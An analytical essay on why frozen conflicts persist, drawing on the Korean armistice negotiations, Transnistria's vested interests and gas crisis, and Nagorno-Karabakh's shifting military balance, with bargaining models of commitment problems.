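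The talks opened at Kaesong on 10 July 1951. The two sides agreed to keep fighting during them, because neither trusted the other to observe a truce. After two weeks of haggling over the agenda, they turned to where the armistice line should run. China and North Korea wanted the 38th parallel, while the UNC wanted the front, which lay mostly farther north. The Communist delegation suspended the talks on 23 August, accusing the UNC of flying over the neutral zone. The UNC then launched several offensives, in which it suffered many casualties and its opponents suffered far more. The talks resumed at nearby Panmunjom on 25 October, and by late November the two sides had agreed to use the front. Here, military pressure does seem to have helped produce a compromise.

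The agreement led to something close to a pause, because the UNC offered to treat the current front as the final line if the two sides completed an armistice within thirty days. Neither side had much reason to fight for more ground that month, and the Communist forces used the time to strengthen their positions and resupply. The deadline passed without an armistice. From then on the front moved only slightly, although the battles for small pieces of territory remained deadly.

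In early 1952 the talks stalled over prisoners of war. Some of the UNC's prisoners were former Chinese Nationalist soldiers whom the Communists had forced into their army, and others were South Koreans whom the North had conscripted. Many did not want to go back. The UNC insisted that prisoners be allowed to refuse repatriation, partly because President Truman thought it immoral to return them by force. China and North Korea demanded all of them back under the 1949 Geneva Convention. By May repatriation was the only issue left. The UNC broke off the talks on 8 October 1952, and they did not fully resume for more than six months.

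The deadlock ended after both the United States and the Soviet Union had changed leaders. Dwight Eisenhower, who during his campaign had raised the possibility of using atomic weapons, became president in January 1953. Joseph Stalin had encouraged China and North Korea to bargain hard because he thought a longer war would drain the United States. He died in March, and his successors pressed both countries to end the deadlock. On 4 June the Communist side accepted a revised UNC offer that still allowed prisoners to refuse repatriation.

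South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, opposed any armistice that left the country divided. On 18 June 1953 he released about 25,000 anti-Communist prisoners, which nearly wrecked the agreement. China and North Korea responded with a final offensive in July, but they signed the armistice on 27 July.

### What the negotiation records add

The UNC's stenographers recorded 713 meetings in about 7,000 pages of transcripts. Min used them to test whether recent fighting affected how the delegates negotiated. He classified 800 passages by hand, counting a passage as sincere if it dealt only with concrete points on the agenda and as insincere if it was hostile or obstructive. He then trained a computer model on these examples and used it to classify the rest. It labelled 61% of the statements as sincere.

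The delegates alternated between serious discussion and abuse, without moving steadily towards agreement. They were more constructive after fighting that had moved the front or caused heavy losses. At a formal session, a United Nations Command (UNC) statement had a 38% chance of being sincere when recent movement and losses were at their lowest, and a 70% chance when both were at their highest. The UNC responded more to losing ground, while the Communist side responded more to having soldiers captured.

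This is good evidence that the fighting affected the talks, but Min's measure captures the delegates' language, not their willingness to concede. In February 1952, for example, the Communist delegation proposed the Soviet Union as one of the neutral countries to supervise the armistice, though Soviet pilots were secretly fighting in the war. Min acknowledges that his method might class this proposal as sincere, but points out that it did detect the angry exchanges that followed, in which the share of insincere statements about neutral countries rose from about 59% to 81%.

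His data on Communist losses are also weak. He had to use the number of prisoners taken in place of casualties, and about 18% of the military reports lack that number, mostly from September 1952 onwards. He found that the talks became more constructive after Stalin's death, even when he controlled for the fighting. That supports the usual view that political change in Moscow helped end the war, apart from what the armies had learned.

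### Geneva and the missing peace treaty

The armistice created a demilitarized zone and recommended a political conference within three months to discuss the withdrawal of foreign troops and the future of Korea. South Korea never signed the armistice. American, Chinese and North Korean officials failed to agree on arrangements for the conference, which did not open until 26 April 1954, in Geneva.

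South Korea and its allies wanted elections under UN supervision, with seats in proportion to population. This would have favoured the South, which had more than twice as many people as the North. North Korea wanted a joint commission, in which it would have an effective veto, to organise the elections after foreign troops had left. Each plan threatened the survival of the other side's government. On 15 June the countries that had fought on the UN side ended the Korean talks without an agreement.

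Later attempts produced only declarations and partial agreements. In December 1991 the two Koreas signed an agreement on reconciliation and non-aggression and promised to work towards turning the armistice into a lasting peace. Talks that included China and the United States from 1997 to 1999 produced no treaty. In April 2018 the two Korean leaders set out to declare a formal end to the war by the end of that year, but did not do so. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, abandoned the goal of peaceful reunification around the start of 2024. As of late 2026, the armistice is still in force and there is no peace treaty.

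### Did the armistice delay a settlement?

The Korean armistice came after three years of fighting, the last two of them during negotiations, so it was not the kind of rushed ceasefire Luttwak criticises. Those two years accounted for about half of China's casualties and almost half of the UNC's fifty deadliest days. The two sides agreed on prisoners and on an armistice line close to the 1951 front, but they did not settle who should govern Korea.

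This counts against the view that more fighting would have brought a treaty, though less strongly than it first seems. The UNC had insisted on limiting the talks to military questions, so the delegates never seriously tried to settle Korea's future. If they had, continued fighting might have put more pressure on them to agree. But the governments did try at Geneva, less than a year after the war, when its costs and lessons were still fresh, and they failed.

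A ceasefire in July 1951 would probably have left Korea divided along much the same line and saved a great many lives. It might also have been less stable than the 1953 armistice, because some leaders could still have hoped that one more offensive would succeed. Two more years of fighting may have convinced them that it wouldn't, which would be a benefit. The size of that benefit is hard to know, because other things also discouraged a new war.

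The most important of these was deterrence. The United States signed a defence treaty with South Korea in October 1953 and kept troops there. Chinese troops stayed in the North until 1958, and in 1961 North Korea signed defence treaties with both China and the Soviet Union. A new attack would have risked a war between great powers, as in the version of the example where allies make renewed war much more damaging. This can explain why the armistice held even if the two Koreas still disagreed about who would win. It also explains why they could manage without a peace treaty, since the alliances already protected them from the danger a peace treaty was supposed to remove.

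The alliances may also have made compromise less attractive. Min found that in wars since 1945, negotiations ended sooner when one of the warring states had a superpower ally, and he suggests that such states feel less need to make concessions. His evidence comes from talks held during wars, so it applies only loosely to Korea after 1953.

Uncertainty about military strength is a weaker explanation for the missing treaty. By the early 1990s South Korea's economy was many times larger than the North's, and the Soviet Union and China had both established diplomatic relations with Seoul. Everyone could see without another battle that the balance had shifted. If uncertainty had been the main obstacle, a treaty should have become easier to reach. North Korea's nuclear programme later made the balance harder to judge, but there had been no treaty before that either.

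The commitment problem fits the failure at Geneva better. A united Korea would have needed one government, and whichever side controlled it could have used the police and army against the other. Neither side could credibly promise not to do this. A peace treaty that kept two states would have avoided that problem, but for decades both governments claimed the whole peninsula. North Korea also wanted American troops to leave, while South Korea relied on them for protection. More fighting could have settled these questions if one side had conquered the other, but both had tried that in 1950 and failed.

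## How a frozen conflict creates groups that gain from it, and the case of Transnistria

The lack of a settlement does little harm to the leaders in Cyprus and Korea. In some frozen conflicts, certain people are better off without a settlement than they would be under any deal they are likely to be offered. They already have what they want, so they aren't waiting for the other side to give in.

### How a halt creates beneficiaries

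When a separatist war stops without a settlement, the people who led the fighting usually still control the territory. They have to pay their soldiers, so they collect taxes and customs duties. Within a few years they have ministries, courts, border guards and an army, and thousands of people would lose their jobs if the territory rejoined the state it broke away from. The new government also runs the schools, and eventually many of its citizens have never lived under another one.

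Traders gain because the parent state can't police the territory's outer border. They can import goods across it without paying duty and sell them in the rest of the country, usually with help from officials who take a share.

The parent state's politicians may prefer to wait even if they take no bribes. Reunification could bring them hostile voters, large bills for pensions and repairs, and a constitution that gives the former separatists a veto. The breakaway territory often also has a patron state, an outside power that supports it. The patron gets a military foothold and a way to pressure the parent state, and it could lose both in a settlement.

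These groups may refuse even a generous buyout, because once they have handed over the customs posts and the army, they can't make the government keep paying. This is another commitment problem, and it can block a settlement that would benefit most people on both sides. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reunification would make the population better off by 100 a year and cost the few people who control the customs posts and the largest firms 20. The gains would be more than enough to compensate those few, but they may still refuse if nothing guarantees the payments.

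### King's evidence

The political scientist Charles King set out the main version of this argument in *The Benefits of Ethnic War* (2001). He compared four de facto states that emerged from wars in the early 1990s: Transnistria in Moldova, Abkhazia and South Ossetia in Georgia, and Nagorno-Karabakh in Azerbaijan. In his account, people find ways to profit from the chaos of war, and their networks then become the institutions of a state. He described four things that sustained these states: the economics of weak government, outside support, schools and culture that glorified the separatist cause, and the complicity of the central governments. His sources included World Bank reports, local history books and his own interviews with officials, aid workers and steelworkers.

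At a hearing in Washington in September 2001, King said that Moldovan customs officials had registered four times as many imports for Transnistria as for the rest of Moldova in 1998, though only about 17% of the population lived there (transcript in Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, *Moldova*, 2001). That is almost twenty times as much per person. Total cigarette imports registered for Transnistria were about 6,000 times as large as those for the rest of the country. King concluded that corrupt officials were diverting the goods to the wider Moldovan market, since Transnistria's residents could hardly have smoked that many cigarettes themselves.

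The figures are strong evidence of fraud, and the customs office could hardly have missed it, because its own staff registered the goods. They are weaker evidence that the fraud prevented a settlement, because they don't show whether the people who profited also influenced Moldova's position in the talks. King told the hearing that the government then in office was doing more against customs fraud than any before it, though he expected powerful officials to resist.

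His choice of cases is a bigger limitation, because all four wars ended in a de facto state that still existed when he wrote. These cases can show how vested interests help such a state survive, but not how often a halt in fighting produces one.

### Transnistria from 1989 to 2024

Transnistria is a narrow strip of land, mostly on the east bank of the river Dniester, that had much of Soviet Moldova's heavy industry. The managers of many of its factories answered directly to Moscow and didn't want to answer to Chisinau, the Moldovan capital, according to *Moldova* (2003), a report by the International Crisis Group, which researches conflicts. In 1989 Moldova made Moldovan, which is essentially Romanian, the state language, and many Russian speakers feared for their jobs. Transnistria declared itself separate in September 1990.

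Scattered clashes grew into a war in the spring of 1992. In June Moldovan forces tried to take the city of Bender, and the Russian 14th Army, a former Soviet force stationed in the region, helped the separatists drive them back. The presidents of Moldova and Russia signed a ceasefire on 21 July. It created a security zone that Russian, Moldovan and Transnistrian peacekeepers still patrol together.

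The war left more than 1,000 people dead or wounded and drove about 130,000 from their homes, according to one of King's books, quoted in Far Outliers' *Transnistria* (2004). Very few people have died in the conflict since. When a Russian peacekeeper shot dead an 18-year-old Moldovan at a checkpoint in January 2012, the death was unusual enough to cause protests and a diplomatic dispute.

ICG thought Transnistria had the best prospects of a settlement among the four conflicts King had studied, because the fighting had been short and had left little ethnic hatred. It attributed the lack of one largely to the many people with an interest in the status quo.

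Russian gas became the most valuable part of that status quo. Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, supplied Transnistria without insisting on payment and added the cost to the debts of Moldova's gas company. Transnistria's government sold the gas cheaply to homes and factories and kept the money. A Russian-owned power station at Cuciurgan also burned the gas to make electricity for the rest of Moldova, so Moldovan households helped fund the separatist budget through their electricity bills. In the early 2000s the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, put Transnistria's gas debt at more than $600 million. By the 2020s Gazprom was claiming about $7 billion.

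The two sides came closest to a settlement in November 2003, with a plan by the Russian official Dmitry Kozak. His memorandum would have made Moldova a federation with Transnistria and Gagauzia, a small autonomous region in the south. These two regions had about 18% of the population but would have held half the seats in the upper house. Russia also wanted to keep troops in the country until as late as 2020. Moldova's president, Vladimir Voronin, initialled the text but refused to sign it after protests in Chisinau and objections from Western governments.

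The plan would have let Transnistria's leaders keep much of what they had, including Russian protection. It failed because it would have given two small regions a veto and kept foreign troops in Moldova. Those terms would explain the Moldovan president's refusal even if no one in Chisinau had profited from smuggling.

From 2005, Moldova and Transnistria negotiated in the "5+2" format, with Russia, Ukraine and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) as mediators and the EU and the United States as observers. Formal talks broke down in 2006 and resumed in 2011. They produced useful agreements on things such as university diplomas, car number plates and a bridge over the Dniester, but none on Transnistria's status. The group last met in October 2019, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 put two of the mediators at war.

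Meanwhile, the smuggling that King described became much harder. In 2006 Ukraine began to require Moldovan customs papers for Transnistrian exports, so firms had to register in Chisinau. In 2022 it closed its border with Transnistria. Registered firms gained access to European markets, and since 2016 they have been able to use Moldova's free-trade agreement with the EU. In 2024 the EU took 83% of Transnistria's exports, up from 56.9% in 2021, according to HotNews.ro's *Un teritoriu „al oligarhilor pragmatici”* (2026). Part of this increase may be due to the loss of trade through Ukraine.

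ICG had recommended a unified customs system to reduce the benefits of the status quo. Something close to that now exists, but there is still no settlement, so smuggling can't have been the only thing keeping the conflict frozen. Legal trade has given Transnistria's businesses, above all the dominant conglomerate Sheriff, a reason to stay on good terms with Chisinau, but they have little reason to push for reunification because they can already sell to the EU without it.

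### The gas crisis and the position in late 2026

The contract that let Russian gas cross Ukraine expired on 31 December 2024, and Ukraine refused to renew it. Gazprom could have sent some gas through Turkey and the Balkans instead, but it stopped deliveries completely, citing a debt that Moldova disputes. Transnistria lost its central heating and hot water, and most of its factories closed. Three people died of carbon monoxide poisoning. Energy prices rose sharply in the rest of Moldova because the cheap electricity from Cuciurgan had stopped too.

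The EU paid for emergency gas and then offered Transnistria a further €60 million, on conditions that included raising consumer prices. Transnistria's leaders turned down the money and accepted gas that Russia would finance. The journalist Sanda Frunze (2026) reports in *Krasnoselski îi mulțumește Moscovei pentru ajutorul promis Transnistriei* that the region has since bought gas on the European market from the Hungarian company MET, through a foreign intermediary that the Moldovan authorities vetted. In November 2026 a Transnistrian official said there was enough money to buy gas until 1 April. The Moldovan government says the arrangement can't continue indefinitely.

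So a freeze can begin to hurt without a return to war. Transnistria's economy shrank by 18% in 2025, according to Mesazhi's *Shteti fantazmë i Putinit*. The government cut its spending by a billion roubles in 2026, according to ZdG's *Krasnoselski este încă la Moscova, dar „lucrează”* (2026). The population was about 650,000 when King testified and is now around 350,000, according to Mesazhi.

This hardship has not yet brought a settlement. Most of it fell on residents, who have little influence over the government, and Russia gave the leaders enough help to avoid asking Chisinau for terms. Zartman's idea of ripeness also requires a way out, and it's hard to see one that would attract the leaders. When Transnistria's leader, Vadim Krasnoselski, returned from Moscow in November 2026 with a medal from Vladimir Putin, the Moldovan authorities banned him from leaving the country for five years.

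The crisis did shift power towards Chisinau, which now has a say in how Transnistria pays for its gas as well as how it exports. Ordinary people may also be less attached to separation than King expected. He told the 2001 hearing that neither the children in Transnistria's schools nor their parents would accept a settlement that didn't in some way recognise their independence. HotNews.ro cites a 2026 poll in which 53% of residents said they would vote to rejoin Moldova. People under an authoritarian government may not answer pollsters freely, but the result is still surprising after more than thirty years of separate schooling. In the 2025–26 school year, 94.4% of pupils there studied in Russian, according to HotNews.ro's *În timp ce Republica Moldova avansează pe calea integrării în UE* (2026), and Russia was paying for new textbooks.

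Moldova loses less by leaving the dispute unresolved because the EU, as it did with Cyprus, is offering membership without requiring a settlement first. The EU opened the first group of chapters in Moldova's membership negotiations in June 2026, and its foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, has said that Transnistria will not block accession.

Russia reportedly proposed a new plan during talks on Ukraine in Abu Dhabi in November 2026. Under the plan, Moldova would become a federation, Russian troops would leave, and Transnistria and Gagauzia could hold referendums on independence if Moldova joined the EU. The Moldovan government dismissed the reports as scare tactics, according to HotNews.ro's *Plan descoperit de presa germană*. Frunze (2026), in *Rusia ar vrea să impună federalizarea Republicii Moldova*, notes that the Kremlin has not confirmed the plan, and that Russia promised in 1999 to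 withdraw its troops by the end of 2002. About 1,500 Russian troops are still there. As of late November, Transnistria was due to elect Krasnoselski's successor on 13 December.

### Whether the ceasefire or Russia created these interests

Some of the interests are older than the ceasefire. The factory managers who didn't want to answer to Chisinau felt that way before the fighting began, and King traces the profitable networks to the war itself. A longer war would have had profiteers too. The ceasefire gave the wartime leadership time to turn itself into a government with a customs service and an army.

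In a 2001 article, King treated interests inside the divided countries as a more serious obstacle to a settlement than Russia. He told the Washington hearing that Transnistria could probably defeat Moldova's army without Russian help, and that withdrawing the Russian troops would change little, partly because many of their officers had already retired there or joined the separatist forces. But those officers and many of the separatists' weapons had come from the 14th Army, which King held largely responsible for the outbreak of violence. And when Gazprom stopped supplying gas in 2025, Transnistria's economy began to fail within days, which makes it hard to see Russia as secondary, at least by then.

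Gagauzia declared itself separate from Moldova in August 1990, shortly before Transnistria did and for some of the same reasons. It also ran its own affairs for several years without a settlement, but in December 1994 it accepted autonomy within Moldova. No Russian army had fought on its side, and it had neither a large steel plant nor a power station running on free gas. It had also never fought a full-scale war, which must have made compromise easier, so the comparison can't isolate Russia's influence. But it shows that a few years of unrecognised self-government don't always create interests strong enough to prevent a deal.

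Russia is probably a bigger cause of the deadlock than the ceasefire is, though their effects are hard to separate because Russia's intervention decided the terms of the ceasefire. By July 1992 Moldova was facing an army it couldn't defeat. Fighting on would probably have caused more deaths and left Transnistria just as separate.

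## How military strength shifts during a frozen conflict, and the case of Nagorno-Karabakh

Moldova never came close to matching the Russian army, so the military balance in Transnistria changed little over thirty years. In Nagorno-Karabakh, however, Azerbaijan lost the first war and then used the freeze to overtake Armenia in military strength.

A ceasefire stops the front line from moving, but one side's economy can still outgrow the other's, and both sides can buy weapons and look for allies. After some years, the front line may no longer match what each side could win by fighting.

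### Why a shift in strength can block a deal

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in military strength has to be to prevent a peaceful bargain. In his basic model, two states divide a territory, and either can start a war in which the winner takes everything. War also destroys a fraction d of the territory's value. A state with a chance p of winning will accept no share smaller than p(1 − d). Its opponent will concede up to d more than that, because the two states together save d by not fighting.

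Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth 100 a year, and A's chance of winning a war rises from 30% to 70% during a freeze. The table shows the shares of this value that A could receive in a deal both sides would prefer over war.

| Cost of war | Acceptable shares for A at the start | Acceptable shares for A at the end |
|---|---|---|
| War destroys 20% of the value | 24 to 44 | 56 to 76 |
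| War destroys 40% of the value | 18 to 58 | 42 to 82 |

In the first row, no division is acceptable to both sides at both times. If they agree at the start that A gets 34, A will later demand more or attack, because by then it can expect 56 from a war. B foresees this and has no reason to trust A's promise. B may even fight immediately, since it expects 56 from a war now and can keep at most 44 later. In the second row, war is more destructive, and a deal that gives A between 42 and 58 is acceptable to both sides at both times. A settlement can therefore survive a large shift in strength if a war to reopen it would be destructive enough.

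In Powell's model, the shift must also be rapid to cause a war. If A's chance of winning rises by two percentage points a year for twenty years, each year's change is worth only 1.6 to B, while a war would destroy 20. The model therefore predicts that B will make a series of small concessions when power shifts slowly, and a war during a slow shift needs some further explanation.

One possibility is that the territory is hard to hand over in small pieces. Some land, such as a mountain pass, also brings military strength, so giving it up makes the next demand harder to resist. Powell finds that this guarantees a war only if the gain in strength is fairly large. If war would destroy a fifth of the value of what is in dispute, for example, the concession would have to raise the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points.

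A's leaders also have a reason to hold out. Suppose B controls all the territory during the freeze, and A's leaders discount the future by 2% a year. Getting 56 in twenty years' time is worth about 38 to them today, so they will refuse a binding deal that gives them less. At a 5% discount rate it is worth about 21, which is less than the 24 they could expect from fighting immediately, so waiting is no longer worthwhile. A would sign a deal that it could reopen later, but B has little reason to offer one.

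Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that models of this kind predict that rising states will keep the peace while they grow. Germany and Japan did not do so before the Second World War, but Azerbaijan more or less did for 22 years.

### The first war and the 1994 ceasefire

Nagorno-Karabakh was a mostly Armenian autonomous region of Soviet Azerbaijan. In 1988 its leaders asked to join Soviet Armenia, and the violence that followed grew into a full-scale war after the Soviet Union broke up. By the spring of 1994 Armenian forces held most of the region and all or part of seven Azerbaijani districts around it. Two of these, Lachin and Kelbajar, lie between Nagorno-Karabakh and Armenia. The war killed more than 20,000 people and drove about a million, most of them Azerbaijanis, from their homes.

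The ceasefire took effect on 12 May 1994. It had no peacekeepers and only a handful of international observers, so it was little more than a halt in the fighting. Nagorno-Karabakh became a de facto state that depended on Armenia. Russia, France and the United States led the search for a settlement as co-chairs of the Minsk Group, a mediating body of the OSCE.

### The proposals of 1997 and 1998

The Armenian side came closest to agreeing on a compromise in the summer of 1997. Jirair Libaridian, then Armenia's negotiator, recalls the key meeting in Aravot's *The step-by-step approach, the package deal, and forgotten moments* (2017). On 14 June the leaders of Armenia and Nagorno-Karabakh met in Yerevan. Armenia's president, Levon Ter-Petrosyan, proposed returning six of the seven districts in exchange for a peace treaty. The Armenians would keep Lachin, Nagorno-Karabakh would keep its army,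 and the two sides would negotiate its status later. Nobody objected, though Karabakh's defence minister asked whether they could keep Kelbajar as well.

In September the Minsk Group proposed a plan along these lines. Azerbaijan accepted it, Armenia accepted it with reservations and Nagorno-Karabakh rejected it outright, according to USIP, an American peace research institute. Several of the ministers who had raised no objection in June then turned against it. Libaridian worked from notes he had taken straight after the meeting, but he had also served the president whose policy he was defending.

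The dispute peaked at a meeting of Armenia's Security Council in January 1998. *President Levon Ter-Petrosyan's speech in the extended meeting of the Security Council* (Ter-Petrosyan, 1998) summarised his opponents' views before answering them. By his account, two ministers wanted a policy of "actively freezing the situation", and one of them thought Armenia should compromise only when it had to. Karabakh's leader, Arkadi Ghukasyan, thought Azerbaijan might find a pretext to break the agreement. Serzh Sargsyan, a minister who later became president, warned that the army would struggle to fortify new positions behind the districts it gave up.

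The last two objections are commitment problems of the kind Powell describes. Ter-Petrosyan mostly answered the others. He argued that the closed borders with Azerbaijan and Turkey raised Armenia's transport costs by about 30%, that growth was slowing and that Russia would eventually want good relations with Azerbaijan because it exported oil. "Tomorrow Armenia will not be stronger than today," he told the ministers, so any later settlement would be worse for Armenia. He resigned within a month. His prime minister, Robert Kocharyan, succeeded him and had opposed the plan.

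Ter-Petrosyan was right about the balance of power but wrong about the economy. He expected a recession within a year or two, but Armenia's economy grew by more than 10% a year for much of the 2000s. Azerbaijan's grew even faster, especially after a new pipeline began delivering its oil to Turkey's Mediterranean coast in 2006. If Armenia's government judged the trend by its own country's growth, it could easily have thought that waiting would strengthen its position.

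Azerbaijan also refused terms. In November 1998 the mediators suggested a "common state" of Azerbaijan and Nagorno-Karabakh. Heydar Aliyev Heritage, an online library about Azerbaijan's president at the time, objects that the plan would have given the region equal status with the country it belonged to. From 2007 talks centred on the Madrid Principles, under which the Armenians would return the surrounding districts, keep a corridor through Lachin and receive a vote on Nagorno-Karabakh's status at some later date. Armenia's former leaders say that Azerbaijan repeatedly turned down versions of these principles.

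### Rearmament and the war of 2016

By 2011 Azerbaijan's military budget, at about $3 billion, was larger than Armenia's entire state budget. For most of the following decade, Azerbaijan spent several times as much on its forces as Armenia did. The two countries devoted broadly similar shares of their income to defence, so most of the gap came from Azerbaijan's larger economy, which Armenia could not match. Russia, Armenia's formal ally, sold weapons to both. In August 2016 Vladimir Putin defended the sales by saying that a country with Azerbaijan's oil income could buy weapons anywhere (commonspace.eu, *Putin spells out vision on Karabakh*, 2016).

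In April 2016 Azerbaijan attacked along the front line and took a few positions in four days of fighting that killed around 200 people. The gains were small, but they showed that Azerbaijan could now break through defences that Armenians had thought secure.

Serzh Sargsyan, by then president, wrote to Putin on 5 August 2016 that the military balance had been upset and that renewed fighting was likely, according to the Government of Armenia's *What does the Karabakh negotiation package reveal?* (2025). He also complained that a statement about the region's status was too little in return for territory. The present government published the letter to show that its predecessors had left it in a hopeless position, so its commentary is partisan, but the letter suggests that Armenia's leader understood the trend four years before the decisive war.

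He would have struggled to act on it. That July about thirty armed men had seized a police base in Yerevan and held it for two weeks to protest plans to "surrender" Karabakh. Turan's *Putin calls Serjik to clarify the matters* (2016) reported that Sargsyan publicly rejected a gradual settlement.

### The 2019 plan and the war of 2020

Nikol Pashinyan came to power in 2018 after mass protests. In 2019 the mediators gave him an updated version of the Madrid Principles. It provided for a legally binding vote by Nagorno-Karabakh's population, with no limit on the wording of the question, according to Azatutyun's *Pashinian On Defensive After Disclosing 2019 Karabakh Peace Plan* (2025). In a secret recording from that year, Pashinyan opposes the plan because it would not immediately formalise the region's separation from Azerbaijan. He has since said that the concessions would have deprived Armenia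 of its independence.

His critics say this refusal caused the war. But the plan had a serious weakness, because the Armenians would have handed over land at the start in exchange for a vote that a much stronger Azerbaijan could later prevent. The Armenian analyst Lilit Dallakyan, quoted in JAMnews' *Armenia-Azerbaijan talks*, notes that the 2016 and 2019 texts no longer specified who could take part in the vote, and she thinks Azerbaijan would have kept postponing it.

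Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020 with Turkish support, using Turkish and Israeli drones that Armenia had no good defence against. The war lasted 44 days and killed about 7,000 people. Azerbaijan recaptured part of Nagorno-Karabakh, including the hilltop town of Shusha, and much of the surrounding territory. The ceasefire that Russia brokered on 9 November required Armenia to hand over the rest of the surrounding territory. About 2,000 Russian peacekeepers were to protect the part of Nagorno-Karabakh that Armenians still held and keep its one road to Armenia open.

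### The takeover of 2023 and the unsigned treaty

Azerbaijan began blocking the road in late 2022, saying that Armenians were using it to smuggle weapons and minerals, and the Russian troops did not intervene. After months of worsening shortages of food and medicine, Azerbaijan launched an offensive in September 2023, and the Karabakh authorities surrendered after a day. Most of the region's 120,000 Armenians then fled to Armenia despite Azerbaijani promises to respect their rights, as the Los Angeles Times' *Armenian prime minister proposes new constitution in bid for peace with Azerbaijan* (2026) reports.

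The two governments then negotiated directly. On 8 August 2025 their foreign ministers initialled a peace treaty in Washington, while Pashinyan and Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, signed a joint declaration with Donald Trump. The Minsk Group formally dissolved on 1 December, according to The Armenian Weekly's *Armenian government publishes Karabakh files; opposition says key documents still hidden* (2025).

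As of late November 2026, neither Armenia nor Azerbaijan has signed or ratified the treaty. Azerbaijan insists that Armenia first change its constitution, whose preamble refers to a document calling for unification with Nagorno-Karabakh (Papachristou, 2026, *Armenia proposes new constitution in step towards peace with Azerbaijan*). Azerbaijan's foreign minister has said the signing could follow a day after the change takes effect (Ashirov, 2026, *Azerbaijan says peace treaty with Armenia could be signed immediately*).

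Pashinyan, who won re-election in June, published a draft constitution without the reference on 23 November. He needs 70 of the 105 members of parliament to call a referendum, and his party has 64. The opposition has refused to support the draft, and he has promised to resign if voters reject it.

### Did the freeze make the outcome worse?

The terms available to the Armenian side did deteriorate, much as the acceptable range moves in the example.

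| Date | The seven districts | Nagorno-Karabakh itself |
|---|---|---|
| September 1997 proposal | Armenians return six and keep Lachin for the time being | Keeps its own government and army, with its status left for later talks |
| Madrid Principles, 2007 onwards | Armenians return the districts but keep a corridor through Lachin | Interim status, then a vote |
| November 2020 ceasefire | Armenians lose all seven, with Russian troops on the Lachin road | Azerbaijan holds part of it, and the ceasefire leaves the status of the rest open |
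| September 2023 | Azerbaijan holds all seven | Azerbaijan takes full control, and most Armenians leave |

It is less clear how much of this shift the ceasefire caused. Azerbaijan had about twice Armenia's population and far more oil, so it would probably have grown stronger in any case. But the ceasefire helped by giving Azerbaijan time to build a new army. It also helped attract investment. Azerbaijan signed its first big contract with foreign oil companies in September 1994, four months after the fighting stopped, and the companies would have been more hesitant to invest in a country at war. On the other hand, both armies were worn out by May 1994. The Armenians might have taken more land if they had fought on, but they had no obvious way to make Azerbaijan sign it over.

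The Armenian refusals depended on the freeze, though they are often offered as an alternative explanation. Ministers could recommend doing nothing because the front was quiet and the Armenian side held the land. The delay led to a loss because they decided to keep all of the land while their position weakened. That decision looks worse in hindsight than it did in 1998, when they had recently won a war and could not know how much oil would help Azerbaijan.

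They also had good reason to doubt that a deal would last. Oxbridge Partners' *Nagorno Karabakh* describes the Karabakh Armenians' fear that their status would never be resolved once they gave up the districts. Libaridian replies that the UN Security Council would have endorsed the 1997 agreement and given it the force of international law. This isn't very reassuring, because the Council had demanded in 1993 that Armenian forces withdraw from the districts, and they stayed for another 27 years. A reader of Libaridian's article, David Davidian, objected that nobody can know whether Azerbaijan would have carried out each step, and that it might have expelled the Armenians anyway. Azerbaijan's blockade of the road in 2022 makes this fear look more reasonable.

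Even so, accepting the 1997 plan would probably have been better for the Armenians. If Azerbaijan had later broken the agreement, they might have lost everything, but that happened anyway. The main risk of accepting was an earlier defeat, but the plan also offered peacekeepers in the returned districts, open borders and trade, which would have given Azerbaijan more to lose from a new war.

The result was far better for Azerbaijan than any plan the mediators had proposed, so whether the freeze made the final terms worse depends on which side is being considered. The more than half a million Azerbaijanis who had lost their homes by 1994 can now return in principle, after about thirty years. The freeze also kept deaths fairly low for a long time. The fighting between 1994 and 2020 killed a few thousand people at most, compared with more than 20,000 in the first war.

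Luttwak could claim the case as support, since two offensives achieved what 26 years of mediation had not. But the Armenians had also won a clear victory by 1994, and it did not settle the conflict because Azerbaijan was still strong enough to recover. Azerbaijan's ability to recover also explains why a patient Armenia did not attack again while it was still ahead, although the example might suggest it should have. In Powell's model, a victorious state eliminates its opponent and so stops it from growing, which Armenia could never have done to Azerbaijan. Azerbaijan's victory in 2023 was different because it removed the de facto state and nearly everyone who had supported it.

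### What kind of settlement followed

Force, rather than an agreement, decided who would rule Nagorno-Karabakh. The text that the Armenian and Azerbaijani foreign ministers initialled in 2025 confirms the result. Under it, both countries would recognise the old Soviet border and give up claims to each other's territory. The text contains nothing about a right of return for the Karabakh Armenians.

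Relations have improved considerably even though the final treaty has not been signed. Azerbaijan has let 105,000 tonnes of cargo cross its territory to Armenia since November 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Armenia takes major step for peace with Azerbaijan*. Turkey says it is ready to reopen its border with Armenia but will wait until the treaty is signed.

The dispute over the constitution is another commitment problem. Azerbaijan wants Armenia to bind its future governments, in case one of them revives the claim to Karabakh. APA's *Azerbaijani MP* (2026) reported that on 27 November an Azerbaijani member of parliament again called the constitutional amendment the key legal condition for signing. Pashinyan has accepted the demand. He faces the same accusation of surrender that helped bring down Ter-Petrosyan, even though there is no territory left in Karabakh to give up.

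Armenia has no comparable protection against Azerbaijan, whose troops took positions inside Armenia in 2022. A stronger Azerbaijan could still ask for more after signing a peace treaty. Its best reason not to may be commercial, because another war would put a planned road and rail route at risk. The two governments and the United States are planning the route, which would cross southern Armenia and link Azerbaijan to its exclave of Nakhchivan.

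## How a ceasefire can help negotiations

A ceasefire can also make a settlement easier to reach, and mediators who ask for one usually want this as well as to save lives. Clayton and colleagues distinguish two processes that people often lump together as "the peace process". In one, the parties try to stop the violence, and soldiers and technical experts do much of the work. In the other, political leaders negotiate over the issues behind the war. Progress in either process can speed up the other, slow it down, or barely affect it.

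### What a halt does for the negotiators

Leaders find it hard to make concessions to an enemy that is still killing their people. Colombia's government negotiated with the FARC guerrillas from 2012 to 2016 without a joint ceasefire, and public support for the talks fell after major clashes. In El Salvador, the army and the ruling party complained that President Alfredo Cristiani kept making concessions to the FMLN guerrillas and got none in return. A ceasefire would have given him an FMLN concession to show them.

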